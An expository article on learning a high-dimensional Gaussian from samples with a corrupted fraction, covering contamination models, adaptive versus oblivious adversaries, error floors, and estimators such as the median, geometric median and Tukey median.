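# Learning a Gaussian from noisy or adversarially corrupted samples

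## What it means to learn a Gaussian from corrupted samples

Learning a Gaussian from corrupted samples means estimating the mean and covariance of a normal distribution in many dimensions when most of the data points come from that distribution but the rest are wrong. The wrong points may come from a faulty instrument, typing errors or a group of patients that a medical study failed to account for, or an opponent may have planted them. The statistician does not know which points are wrong and assumes nothing about where they lie. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give two settings where the problem is pressing: biological datasets, in which natural outliers are common, and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds fake examples to a machine-learning model's training data.

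The corrupted fraction, written ε (epsilon), is the share of points that are wrong. The good points are called inliers and the wrong ones outliers. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the unknown quantities, and it is robust if a small ε can make the guess only slightly worse. Robust estimators for a single measured quantity are old and easy to compute, but fast ones with good guarantees for data with hundreds of coordinates date only from 2016.

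### The Gaussian and its parameters

A Gaussian in d dimensions is a distribution over vectors, that is, lists of d numbers. Its density at a point x is

(2π)^(−d/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The mean μ is the vector at the centre of the distribution. The covariance Σ is a symmetric d-by-d matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and each off-diagonal entry measures how two coordinates vary together. Together, μ and Σ determine the whole distribution. With 100 coordinates, the mean has 100 unknown numbers and the covariance has 5,050.

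The covariance Σ also gives the spread in directions other than the coordinate axes. If v is a vector of length 1 and every point is projected onto the line through v, the projected values have variance vᵀΣv, which is called the variance along v. When Σ only stretches v, so that Σv = λv for some number λ, v is an eigenvector and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. A covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest variance in any direction. For a two-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates each have variance 2 and have covariance 1 with each other, the eigenvalues are 3, along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, and 1, along the perpendicular diagonal. Eigenvalues matter here because outliers that move the mean far in some direction also increase the variance along it.

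A sample is a set of n points X₁, …, Xₙ drawn independently from the distribution. Estimating μ and Σ means computing guesses μ̂ and Σ̂ from the sample. The textbook guesses are the sample mean, which is the average of the points, and the sample covariance, which is the average of (Xᵢ − μ̂)(Xᵢ − μ̂)ᵀ.

### Measuring how wrong an estimate is

The usual yardstick is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

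TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals half the area between the two density curves. If the estimated Gaussian is within 0.01 of the true one, the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between them. The measure suits corrupted data because mixing a fraction ε of arbitrary points into a Gaussian moves the distribution by at most ε. An error of about ε is therefore a natural goal.

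This definition is hard to compute with directly. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note that the distance has no known closed form in general, but they relate it to distances between the parameters.

The mean is easier to handle than the covariance. Suppose two Gaussians both have the identity matrix I as covariance, so that every direction has variance 1, and their means are a Euclidean distance Δ apart. The event whose probability differs most between them is the half-space of points nearer to the first mean, whose boundary is Δ/2 from each mean. This difference is the total variation distance, and it equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, whatever the dimension d. For small Δ it is about Δ/√(2π), or 0.4Δ. Means 0.1 apart give a total variation distance of 0.04, and means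 4 apart give 0.95.

If the covariance is some other known matrix Σ, a change of coordinates called whitening reduces the problem to this one. Whitening multiplies every point by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σ but with each eigenvalue λ replaced by 1/√λ. The variance in every direction becomes 1, and total variation distance does not change, because an invertible map only relabels the events.

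For the covariance, the distance that matches is the relative Frobenius distance,

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F.

Some papers call it Mahalanobis distance. The matrix inside the bars is the estimate in whitened coordinates, minus what a perfect estimate would give. Each of its eigenvalues λᵢ is the relative error in the variance along one direction, so 0.1 means the estimated variance is 10% too large. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and for a symmetric matrix that sum equals the sum of the λᵢ². For two Gaussians with the same mean, Devroye and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is between 1/100 and 3/2 times the smaller of 1 and this norm. They did not try to optimise those constants.

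The errors λᵢ are squared because evidence adds up over independent directions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data, equals ½ Σᵢ (λᵢ − log(1 + λᵢ)) here, where Σᵢ is a sum over the directions. For small errors, this is roughly ¼ Σᵢ λᵢ². By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, which gives a bound proportional to the Frobenius norm.

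Looking only at the worst single direction can therefore mislead. If an estimate in 10,000 dimensions makes every variance 1% too large, the true and estimated distributions are only about 0.0024 apart in total variation along any one direction. But the relative Frobenius distance is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and the full distributions are about 0.28 apart, because the squared length of a single point is a decent clue to which distribution it came from.

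Measuring the covariance error relative to the true covariance matters as much. If one direction has variance 1 and another has variance 0.0001, an error of 0.01 is negligible in the first but 100 times the true variance in the second. When both the mean and the covariance are off, the triangle inequality bounds the total error by the sum of the two separate errors.

### Constants and logarithms

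Results in this subject usually leave out constants. An error of O(ε) is at most C·ε for some fixed number C that does not depend on ε, d or n. An error of Ω(ε) is at least a constant times ε, and Θ(ε) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(ε), also hides logarithmic factors such as √log(1/ε) or log(1/ε). These factors are modest, about 2.1 and 4.6 respectively at ε = 0.01. The tilde hides only logarithms of the argument, so Õ(ε) hides no dependence on the dimension, whereas a bound containing √log d grows slowly with d. The notation is good for comparing how methods scale but bad for predicting the error on a particular dataset, where it matters whether the constant is 2 or 20.

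### What clean data allow

Without corruption, the sample mean of n points from a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance errs by about √(d/n) in Euclidean distance. Each coordinate of the sample mean has variance 1/n, so the expected squared error over all d coordinates is d/n. Diakonikolas and Kane note that no other estimator can improve on this rate. With 100 coordinates and 10,000 points, the error is around 0.1, or 0.04 in total variation.

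Estimating the covariance takes many more samples. By a similar count, the sample covariance has a relative Frobenius error of about d/√n. For those 10,000 points the error is 1, which makes the estimate nearly useless, and a million points would reduce it to 0.1. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule for clean data. Reaching total variation error ε takes on the order of d/ε² samples when only the mean is unknown, and d²/ε² when the covariance is also unknown. Error on clean data shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but error from outliers does not, because a larger sample contains proportionally more of them.

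### One dimension

Suppose we have the heights of 1,000 adults in centimetres, with a true mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 10, but someone has entered 50 of them in millimetres. The average jumps to about 247 cm and the sample standard deviation to about 334 cm. Even a single bad entry can put the average anywhere, because changing one of n values by L moves the average by L/n, and L has no limit.

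The median barely notices. The standard robust pair in one dimension is

μ̂ = median(X₁, …, Xₙ)

σ̂ = median(|X₁ − μ̂|, …, |Xₙ − μ̂|) / Φ⁻¹(3/4),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The second formula is the scaled median absolute deviation. Half of a Gaussian's mass lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, and 0.6745 is Φ⁻¹(3/4), so dividing by it turns the typical distance from the centre into an estimate of the standard deviation σ. On the corrupted heights the median is about 170.7 cm and the scaled deviation about 10.6 cm.

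Without any inliers being deleted, outliers shift the median most when they all lie on one side, say the right. Half of all the points then lie to the left of the median m, and all of these are inliers, so (1 − ε)·Φ((m − μ)/σ) = ½. For small ε, this requires Φ to be about ½ + ε/2. Since Φ has slope 1/√(2π) near its centre, m is off by about √(π/2)·ε, or 1.25ε, standard deviations. This error depends on the number of outliers, not on how far away they are. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) prove the same constant formally in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*. An adversary who can also delete inliers from the left can roughly double the shift. The same calculation for the scaled median absolute deviation gives a relative error of about 1.2ε when all the outliers are far away.

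Both estimates need enough data for sampling noise to fall below ε. With at least a constant times log(1/δ)/ε² points, the fitted Gaussian is within O(ε) of the true one in total variation, with probability at least 1 − δ. Several other simple estimators do as well up to constants, including the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values before averaging. On clean Gaussian data, however, the median's variance is about π/2 times that of the average, so it needs about 57% more points for the same precision.

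### From Tukey to 2016

The word "robustness" seems to have entered statistics with George Box in 1953, but the subject took shape around a 1960 paper by John Tukey. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, describes the paper's central example. Tukey mixed a standard normal population with a small share of a second one that had the same mean and three times the standard deviation, then compared two measures of spread. On purely normal data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. Two observations in a thousand from the wider population, too few to notice by looking, are enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how sensitive some standard procedures are to seemingly minor deviations.

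Peter Huber's 1964 paper *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, reprinted as Huber (1992), developed the theory for contaminated normal distributions. It found estimators between the mean and the median that are the most robust possible in a precise large-sample sense. In its contamination model, which is still named after Huber, each observation has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution.

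In higher dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately lets small errors add up as the dimension grows, and the estimators that avoid this, such as Tukey's high-dimensional median, are very hard to compute. In 1997 Huber complained that the recent proposals served to prove theorems and could not handle even "medium sized regression problems, with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) quoted this remark in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* and took it as a challenge.

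Until 2016, the error of every known fast method grew like a power of the dimension d, typically ε√d. Two independent papers that year improved on this. In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) reduced the error for the mean to O(ε√log d) when all directions have the same variance. At 10,000 dimensions, √d is 100 and √log d is about 3. Their code took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions. In the first version of *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas and colleagues achieved total variation error Õ(ε), which does not depend on d, for an arbitrary Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance. Their method runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

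The two results are similar when only the mean is unknown. They differ on the covariance, for which Lai and colleagues bound the absolute rather than the relative error. Their method works for a wider range of distributions, but an absolute bound does not guarantee closeness in total variation. If a Gaussian has very unequal variances, the estimate can satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong in the directions where the variance is small.

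A gap remains between what can be estimated from the data and what a computer can estimate in reasonable time. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) still lists robust estimation among the problems with such a gap.

The first step is to choose which kind of corruption to guard against, because that choice determines the smallest achievable error. The next is to estimate the mean, assuming the covariance is known, and then the covariance itself, which is needed to whiten samples from a general Gaussian before the mean algorithm can be used. The remaining steps are to remove the leftover logarithmic factor from the error, work out how many samples are needed, and see how the algorithms perform on real data. The uses in training and steering AI models depend on these results, as does the question of how much we can learn about a trained model from a guarantee about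 a mean and a covariance.

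## Deciding which kind of corruption to guard against

Every guarantee for a robust estimator assumes a particular adversary, and it no longer applies if the real errors in a dataset go beyond what that adversary may do. Statisticians define adversaries through games in which the adversary corrupts a randomly drawn sample and the estimator receives the result with the bad points unmarked. In the games below, the adversary knows the estimator, the true Gaussian and the corrupted fraction ε in advance, and has unlimited computing power. The games differ in whether the adversary sees the sample before choosing the corruptions, and in whether it can remove good points.

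### Three games

In Huber contamination, the adversary picks an outlier distribution E before any data exist. Nature then draws n points independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)·N(μ, Σ) + ε·E.

The adversary can't see or remove any points. It can only choose E, the distribution the outliers are drawn from. The number of outliers is random, and with 10,000 points and ε = 0.05 it averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 22. The model suits an instrument that fails at random, regardless of the true reading. It also suits a study that has merged two populations by mistake, where E is the distribution of the unwanted population. It does not suit a thermometer that fails mostly on hot days, because the bad readings then mostly replace high ones.

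In additive adaptive contamination, the sample starts with (1 − ε)n inliers. The adversary sees all of them and adds εn points anywhere, and the estimator receives the combined set in random order. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, note that security researchers usually call this data poisoning. Data scraped from the web are a natural example, because an attacker can read the same public pages as everyone else and publish new ones, but usually cannot take down other people's.

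In strong contamination, the adversary sees all n points drawn from the Gaussian and replaces any εn of them. This is the right model for an insider who can edit or delete records. Deletion alone does damage. Removing the largest 1% of a big sample from a one-dimensional Gaussian lowers its average by about 0.027 standard deviations and leaves no odd-looking points to find.

Strong contamination also covers the case where there is no adversary and the data come from a distribution that is only approximately Gaussian. Bahng and Zhang (2026) give the argument in the MIT lecture notes *Robust Statistics*. If the real distribution is within ε of a Gaussian in total variation, we can pair each real data point with an imaginary Gaussian one so that the two are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. The real sample is then a Gaussian sample with some points replaced, and the probability of more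 than 2εn replacements shrinks exponentially in εn. An estimator that tolerates a replaced fraction of 2ε therefore works on the real data, and the same reasoning applies to the thermometer.

Papers use the same names for different kinds of corruption. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017), Diakonikolas and colleagues use "strong contamination model" for a model in which the adversary can only add points. Most later papers use the term for one in which the adversary replaces good points with bad ones. Bahng and Zhang define this replacement model and give "Huber contamination" as another name for it, while learning theorists call it "nasty noise". The distinction matters because the 2017 paper's O(ε) error holds only when the adversary adds points, and there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can match it when the adversary can also remove inliers. Comparing two guarantees therefore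 requires checking whether each paper's definition allows good points to be removed.

### Does it help the adversary to see the data?

An adversary is oblivious if it must choose its corruptions before the sample is drawn, and adaptive if it sees the sample first. Some algorithms that tolerate oblivious adversaries fail against adaptive ones. Blanc and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that answers "yes" if the number of heads in a sample of fair coin flips is a multiple of 100. On a large sample, an oblivious adversary can barely move the chance of a "yes" away from 1%, but an adaptive one can count the heads and add a few more to get either answer.

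They proposed fixing this with random subsampling, which means collecting many more points than the algorithm needs and running it on a random selection of them. They proved that this works when the corruption only adds points, and conjectured that it works for every reasonable kind of corruption. Blanc and Valiant (2026) proved the general result in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*.

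Their theorem covers any algorithm A that takes n points. Let k be the number of values that the adversary can give to a single point, counting the point's own value, and let τ be a tolerance. Collect

m = O(n⁴ (ln k)² / τ⁴)

points, let the adaptive adversary corrupt them, and run A on n of the m points, picked at random. For every underlying distribution and every yes-or-no test of the output, the highest probability of a "yes" that this adversary can bring about is within τ of what the oblivious adversary can achieve against A on n points. The test might be whether the estimate misses by more than 0.1. If A fails that test at most 5% of the time against the oblivious adversary, the subsampled version fails at most 5% + τ of the time against the adaptive one.

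The coin example shows why. Suppose the adversary may alter half of the flips. An adaptive adversary can make the sample all heads or all tails, whichever was already more common. No single oblivious strategy can do this, but an oblivious adversary can do it by choosing at random between a strategy that always gives heads and one that always gives tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every adaptive corruption is within τ of some random mixture of oblivious ones. An algorithm that withstands each oblivious corruption in the mixture also withstands the mixture.

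The formula requires an enormous number of samples: for n = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and k = 2, it gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ points before multiplying by its hidden constant. For vectors of real numbers, ln k also grows with the number of coordinates times the bits of precision in each. The theorem therefore establishes what is possible in principle but is no guide to how much data to collect. Some polynomial increase is unavoidable, however. In a task Blanc and Valiant describe, estimating how many of M possible values a uniform distribution takes requires about √M points against oblivious deletion and about M against adaptive deletion.

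The theorem pairs each adaptive adversary only with the oblivious version of the same corruption:

| Adaptive adversary | Oblivious counterpart |
|---|---|
| Adds points after seeing the inliers | Huber contamination |
| Replaces points after seeing the sample | Independent draws from any distribution within total variation ε of the true one |
| Deletes points after seeing the sample | Independent draws from the true distribution, restricted to an event of probability 1 − ε |

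The table does not show how its rows are related. Subsampling can turn an estimator that withstands Huber contamination into one that withstands additive adaptive contamination, but the result may still fail against someone who deletes records.

The dependence on k is also necessary. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a family of distributions that a learner can recover when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not when an adaptive one does, however large the sample. This does not contradict the theorem, because their distributions range over infinitely many values, which makes k infinite. They call the problem somewhat contrived.

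The general theorem isn't needed for estimating the mean of a Gaussian. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) note in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that estimating the mean to within a distance ρ takes on the order of d/ρ² samples against either kind of adversary, as long as ρ is large enough compared with ε to be achievable. The same pattern seems to hold for covariance estimation. They found a difference in a related problem, deciding whether the mean is zero or at least ρ away from zero. Against an adaptive adversary, the tester needs the larger of √d/ρ² and dε²/ρ⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Against an oblivious adversary in very high dimension, about dε³/ρ⁴ are enough, which is smaller by a factor of ε. The adaptive figure stays the same if the adversary can only add points, so the difference comes from the adversary seeing the data.

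Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could partly protect against poisoning, but Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy adds little robustness. For estimating a Gaussian, Blanc and Valiant seem to be right. Even for testing, the advantage of secrecy may be unachievable in practice, because Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that every fast test needs dε²/ρ⁴ samples under plain Huber contamination.

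### Outliers that are shifted copies

In all three games, the error has a floor proportional to ε, however large the sample. Two milder models restrict the corruption enough that the error goes to zero as the sample grows.

The first is mean-shift contamination, in which every outlier comes from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the inliers but a different mean. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) study a version of this in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*. Each point comes from N(μ, I) with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from N(zᵢ, I), where the adversary may choose a different centre zᵢ for every point. A merged subpopulation might look like this if it differs from the rest of the data in its mean but not its spread.

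The error can vanish because every point, corrupted or not, is a centre plus the same kind of noise, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the centres sit exactly at μ. Without the noise, μ would stand out as a spike. We can remove the noise using a Fourier transform, which breaks a distribution down into waves of different frequencies. Adding independent noise multiplies the transform of the centres by the transform of the noise, so dividing by the noise's transform recovers that of the centres. But a Gaussian's transform at frequency ω is only e^(−2π²ω²). To rule out a wrong mean at distance ρ from μ, we need a frequency of at least about ε/ρ, since the adversary can erase the evidence at lower ones. At that frequency the signal has shrunk to e^(−c(ε/ρ)²) for some constant c, so measuring it takes a very large sample.

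*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into bounds. For a Gaussian, d·e^(O((ε/ρ)²)) samples suffice to reach error ρ, up to logarithmic factors, and even one dimension requires e^(Ω((ε/ρ)²)). The error therefore shrinks roughly like ε/√(log n), so going from ten thousand points to a hundred million lowers it by a factor of only about 1.4. Gaussians are especially hard because their Fourier transform decays so fast. For a uniform distribution on an interval, on the order of 1/ρ samples are enough. If the transform is exactly zero above some frequency, the error cannot go to zero, however many samples are available.

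Those bounds count samples and not computing time. The 2025 paper gave the first efficient algorithm for many dimensions, which uses

Õ(d/ρ^(2+o(1)) + 2^(O(1/ρ²)))

samples, runs in time polynomial in n and d, tolerates ε up to 0.49 and does not need to know ε. Earlier methods searched a set of directions that grew exponentially with d. The new algorithm first finds a rough estimate of μ with a standard robust method and moves the origin there. It then gives each point a weight that falls with its distance from the origin, so that remote outliers hardly count, and computes a weighted second-moment matrix with the contribution of pure noise subtracted. Every centre adds a non-negative amount to this matrix, so a direction with almost no excess cannot contain much of the remaining error. The algorithm discards such directions and repeats until about 1/ρ² dimensions are left, few enough for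 an exhaustive search.

### Values that go missing

Sometimes data are missing. Statisticians call values missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the data, and missing at random if the gaps depend only on what was observed. If the gaps may depend on anything, the values are missing not at random. This last kind is common and can make the mean impossible to recover. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) gives the examples of people with depression, who are more likely to hand in incomplete questionnaires, and patients who leave a trial because they tolerate the treatment poorly.

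Realizable contamination is a compromise in which the adversary can hide values selectively but cannot invent any. The adversary chooses a function r(x) between 0 and ε, and each point x goes missing with probability r(x). The estimator receives the surviving points and the number of missing points. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) contrasts this with an "arbitrary" model, the missing-data version of Huber's, in which some of the observations may come from an unrelated distribution. Mean estimation is slower under the arbitrary model.

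Here ε can exceed one half. Under arbitrary corruption that would be hopeless: as Bahng and Zhang point out, an adversary who controls half of the points can mix two distributions in equal parts, and nobody can tell which was the true one. Under realizable contamination every surviving point is genuine, and at every x at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points survive. Suppose we want to tell N(0, 1) from N(ρ, 1). The ratio of their densities at x is exp(ρx − ρ²/2), which grows without limit as x increases. Selective hiding can disguise a ratio of up to 1/(1 − ε) but no more, so the adversary loses control beyond

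x = L/ρ + ρ/2, where L = log(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, this point is 2.1 standard deviations out, and about 2% of a standard normal lies beyond it. With ρ = 0.2, it is 4.7 standard deviations out, and only about one sample in 700,000 lies beyond it.

Since the evidence is in the tails, accuracy is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas quote a sample requirement from earlier work of about

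d/(ρ²(1 − ε)) + exp(c·L²/ρ²),

where c stands for a constant. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating a mean from the points that are sure to survive, and the second is the cost of seeing enough of the tails. Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, prove a larger requirement for fixed ε, of roughly d·e^(1/ρ²), in which the dimension multiplies the exponential term.

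The estimators that reach these rates take time exponential in d. Both papers give evidence that an efficient algorithm needs far more data, roughly d^(1/ρ²) samples for fixed ε. Leaving out constants, for 100 coordinates and ρ = 0.5 this is 100 million samples instead of about 5,500. The evidence is lower bounds for broad families of algorithms, including statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. Both papers also give algorithms that nearly match the bounds. The algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas replaces the tails with moments, which are averages of products of up to about (L/ρ)² coordinates. Two Gaussians whose means are ρ apart must differ noticeably in at least one of these moments, and the algorithm has to estimate about d^((L/ρ)²) of them. Its running time also contains a factor that does not depend on d but grows extremely fast as ρ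 shrinks.

Covariance estimation is similar. Verchand and colleagues find that estimating the covariance to within a relative spectral distance of ρ, meaning an error of at most ρ in any direction, takes roughly d·e^(1/ρ) samples with unlimited computing time and d^(1/ρ) with an efficient algorithm. They find no such gap in linear regression, where minimising a simple convex function comes close to the best possible error.

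### Choosing a model

The choice depends mainly on whether good records could have disappeared or changed because of what they contained. If so, strong contamination is the safe assumption. If outsiders could only add records, the additive adaptive model is enough. Huber's model also requires the bad records to be independent of the particular good ones in the sample. There is little reason to assume this for Gaussian estimation, since the algorithms in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* already handle an adversary who sees the good records. Also guarding against replaced records increases an efficient algorithm's error by a logarithmic factor, which is modest at realistic values of ε.

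Choosing a milder model requires a positive reason, such as a record of how the gaps arose. With 60% of questionnaires missing, the general-purpose models offer no guarantee, while realizable contamination still allows an accurate estimate. But an estimator that relies on one point in 700,000 can be thrown off by a few typing errors, or by a true distribution whose tails are not quite Gaussian. The mean-shift estimators also require knowing the exact shape of the noise. If either assumption is wrong, the error is no longer guaranteed to vanish.

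Choosing a corruption model also means choosing a value for ε. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies the simpler task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to a constant factor, defending against replacement of a fraction ε takes no more samples than defending against Huber contamination at 2ε, so the two models are close in this task. Misjudging ε can do more harm than choosing the wrong model. For some pairs of distributions, a slight overestimate raises the number of samples needed by a polynomial factor, and a slight underestimate can leave the standard robust test no better than a coin toss, even with unlimited data. The paper constructs these pairs specifically to show this, using only three possible outcomes. Gaussian estimation is less sensitive to ε. If the error bound is proportional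 to ε, assuming twice the true fraction only doubles the bound, so it is better to guess high when ε is uncertain.

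## The best possible error, and why simple estimators miss it

Each corruption model has a smallest error that any estimator can guarantee, even with unlimited data and computing time. The median achieves this error in one dimension. In d dimensions, the error of the obvious estimators is larger by a factor that grows like √d, and the classical estimators that come close to the smallest error take too long to compute.

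### The floor

Take two Gaussians with identity covariance, densities p₁ and p₂, and means a distance Δ apart. If the means are close enough, an adversary in Huber's model can make samples from the two indistinguishable. Its target is the density

(1 − ε)·max(p₁, p₂),

which at every point is the larger of the two densities, scaled down by 1 − ε. The target is never below (1 − ε)p₁, so the adversary can reach it from the first Gaussian by adding outliers wherever p₂ is larger. It can reach the same target from the second Gaussian by adding outliers wherever p₁ is larger. The area under max(p₁, p₂) is 1 plus the total variation distance between the Gaussians. The target must have area 1, so the outliers use up the adversary's budget exactly when that distance is ε/(1 − ε). If the Gaussians are closer than this, the adversary has some outliers left over and can put them in the same place in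 both cases.

The estimator now receives data from the same distribution no matter which Gaussian is the true one. Any estimate is at least Δ/2 from one of the two means, so for at least one of the Gaussians, the error is at least Δ/2 with probability at least 1/2. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that every estimator has an error of Ω(ε), even in Huber's model.

The total variation distance between the two Gaussians is Φ(Δ/2) − Φ(−Δ/2), and setting it equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives a floor of

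Δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The floor is about 0.14 for ε = 0.1 and about 1.25ε for small ε, and it does not depend on the dimension. In one dimension, the median has exactly this worst-case error when the adversary can only add points, so no estimator has a smaller worst-case error in that setting.

An adversary who replaces points can do more damage by turning both Gaussians into their average, (p₁ + p₂)/2. The average is half as far from each Gaussian as they are from each other, so the adversary can make two Gaussians up to 2ε apart indistinguishable. Peng and Neykov (2026) build their lower bound this way in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*. For ε = 0.1, this raises the lower bound on the error to about 0.25.

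Sampling noise adds to the error floor. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove that the best possible error for the mean is, up to a constant, the larger of √(d/n) and ε. With 400 coordinates and 40,000 points, √(d/n) is 0.1, which equals ε when 4,000 of the points are outliers. Fewer than about 4,000 outliers would therefore add little to the error from sampling noise, and if the fraction of outliers is larger, collecting more data hardly helps.

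The floor is this low only because the inliers are Gaussian. Two distributions within ε in total variation can have very different means if they differ far out in the tails. Gaussians can't differ only there, because moving a Gaussian's mean also changes its density near the centre. If we know only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, a fraction ε of the inliers may sit about 1/√ε from the rest and move the mean by about √ε. An adversary can hide this group, so the floor rises to order √ε. If we know only that the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, Diakonikolas and Kane give a floor of order ε√log(1/ε).

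### An example in 400 dimensions

Suppose the data have d = 400 coordinates, the true mean is 0, the covariance is the identity and ε = 0.1. The sample is large enough that we can ignore sampling noise. The adversary puts every outlier at (1, 1, …, 1).

The outliers are only one standard deviation from the mean in each coordinate, and their distance from the mean is √400 = 20. Both values are typical of inliers. An inlier's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 400 squared standard normals, so it averages 400, and nearly all inliers are at a distance between 18 and 22. A distance cutoff low enough to catch the outliers would also remove about half of the inliers.

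The sample mean is (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), a tenth of the way to the outliers. Its error is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so the fitted Gaussian is 0.68 from the true one in total variation. Maximum likelihood does no better because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out, it gives the sample mean for a Gaussian with known covariance.

Each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median is off by the one-dimensional worst case of 0.14, so the total error is 0.14 × 20, or about 2.8. This is worse than the sample mean's error, because outliers at 1 shift a median as much as distant outliers would but shift the mean only a little.

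The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. We can picture every data point pulling on it with the same force, however far away the point is. Suppose the estimate has moved a distance t towards the outliers, which pull it onwards with total force ε. A typical inlier is about √(d + t²) away, in a direction almost perpendicular to the line of movement, so only a fraction t/√(d + t²) of its force pulls the estimate back. The forces balance when

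(1 − ε)·t/√(d + t²) = ε,

which gives t ≈ 2.2. For small ε the solution is about ε√d.

Repeating the calculation in other dimensions, with the outliers still at (1, 1, …, 1), gives the following errors:

| | d = 100 | d = 400 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Floor | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

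The first two estimators make an error of only order ε in each coordinate, but the squares of these d errors add, so the total error is of order ε√d. The geometric median's error also grows with dimension, because the inliers lie so far from the center, in so many different directions, that they barely limit a shift along any one direction.

The damage depends on the outliers lying in the same direction. If the adversary scattered them at distance 20 in random directions, they might be impossible to tell from inliers, but their effects on the sample mean would mostly cancel. An estimator therefore only has to deal with outliers that shift the mean in the same direction. Here they all lie along the main diagonal, 20 standard deviations from the true mean, and a filter that looks for directions of excess variance removes them and leaves little error besides sampling noise.

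### The Tukey median

John Tukey's generalisation of the median checks every direction at once. The depth of a point z is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through z:

D(z) = min over unit vectors v of the share of points with vᵀXᵢ ≥ vᵀz.

The Tukey median is the deepest point, or the centre of the set of deepest points if there is a tie. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (Minsker and Shen, 2024) describes depth in another way, with n·D(z) as the number of data points we would have to delete before z lay outside the convex hull of the rest.

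*When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) gives a short proof that the Tukey median is close to the true mean μ. Here is the proof for ε = 0.1, with unlimited data and outliers that are only added. Every hyperplane through μ has half of the inliers on each side, so each side holds at least 45% of the data. The Tukey median is at least as deep as μ, so each side of every hyperplane through it also holds at least 45% of the data. At most 10 of these percentage points are outliers, so at least 35 are inliers, which is 0.35/0.9 = 38.9% of all the inliers. If the Tukey median is a distance r from μ, the side facing directly away from μ holds a share Φ(−r) of the inliers. So Φ(−r) is at least 0.389, and r is at most 0.28.

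For small ε the same steps give r ≤ 2.5ε, about twice the floor, in any dimension. The estimate does better than this on the 400-dimensional example, where the deepest points form a segment along the diagonal from the true mean to a point 0.28 away, and the centre of the segment is 0.14 from the true mean. If the adversary can also delete inliers, the bound at ε = 0.1 rises to 0.52, which is also about twice the floor.

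With a finite sample, the proof also requires the fraction of inliers in every half-space to be close to its true probability. Half-spaces are a simple enough family that the largest discrepancy is only about √(d/n), so on the order of d/ε² points are enough to keep the error at O(ε). Chen and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind. They also showed that the coordinate-wise median keeps the clean-data error rate only up to about √n outliers, while the Tukey median keeps it up to about √(dn). For 40,000 points in 400 dimensions, these limits are about 200 and 4,000 outliers.

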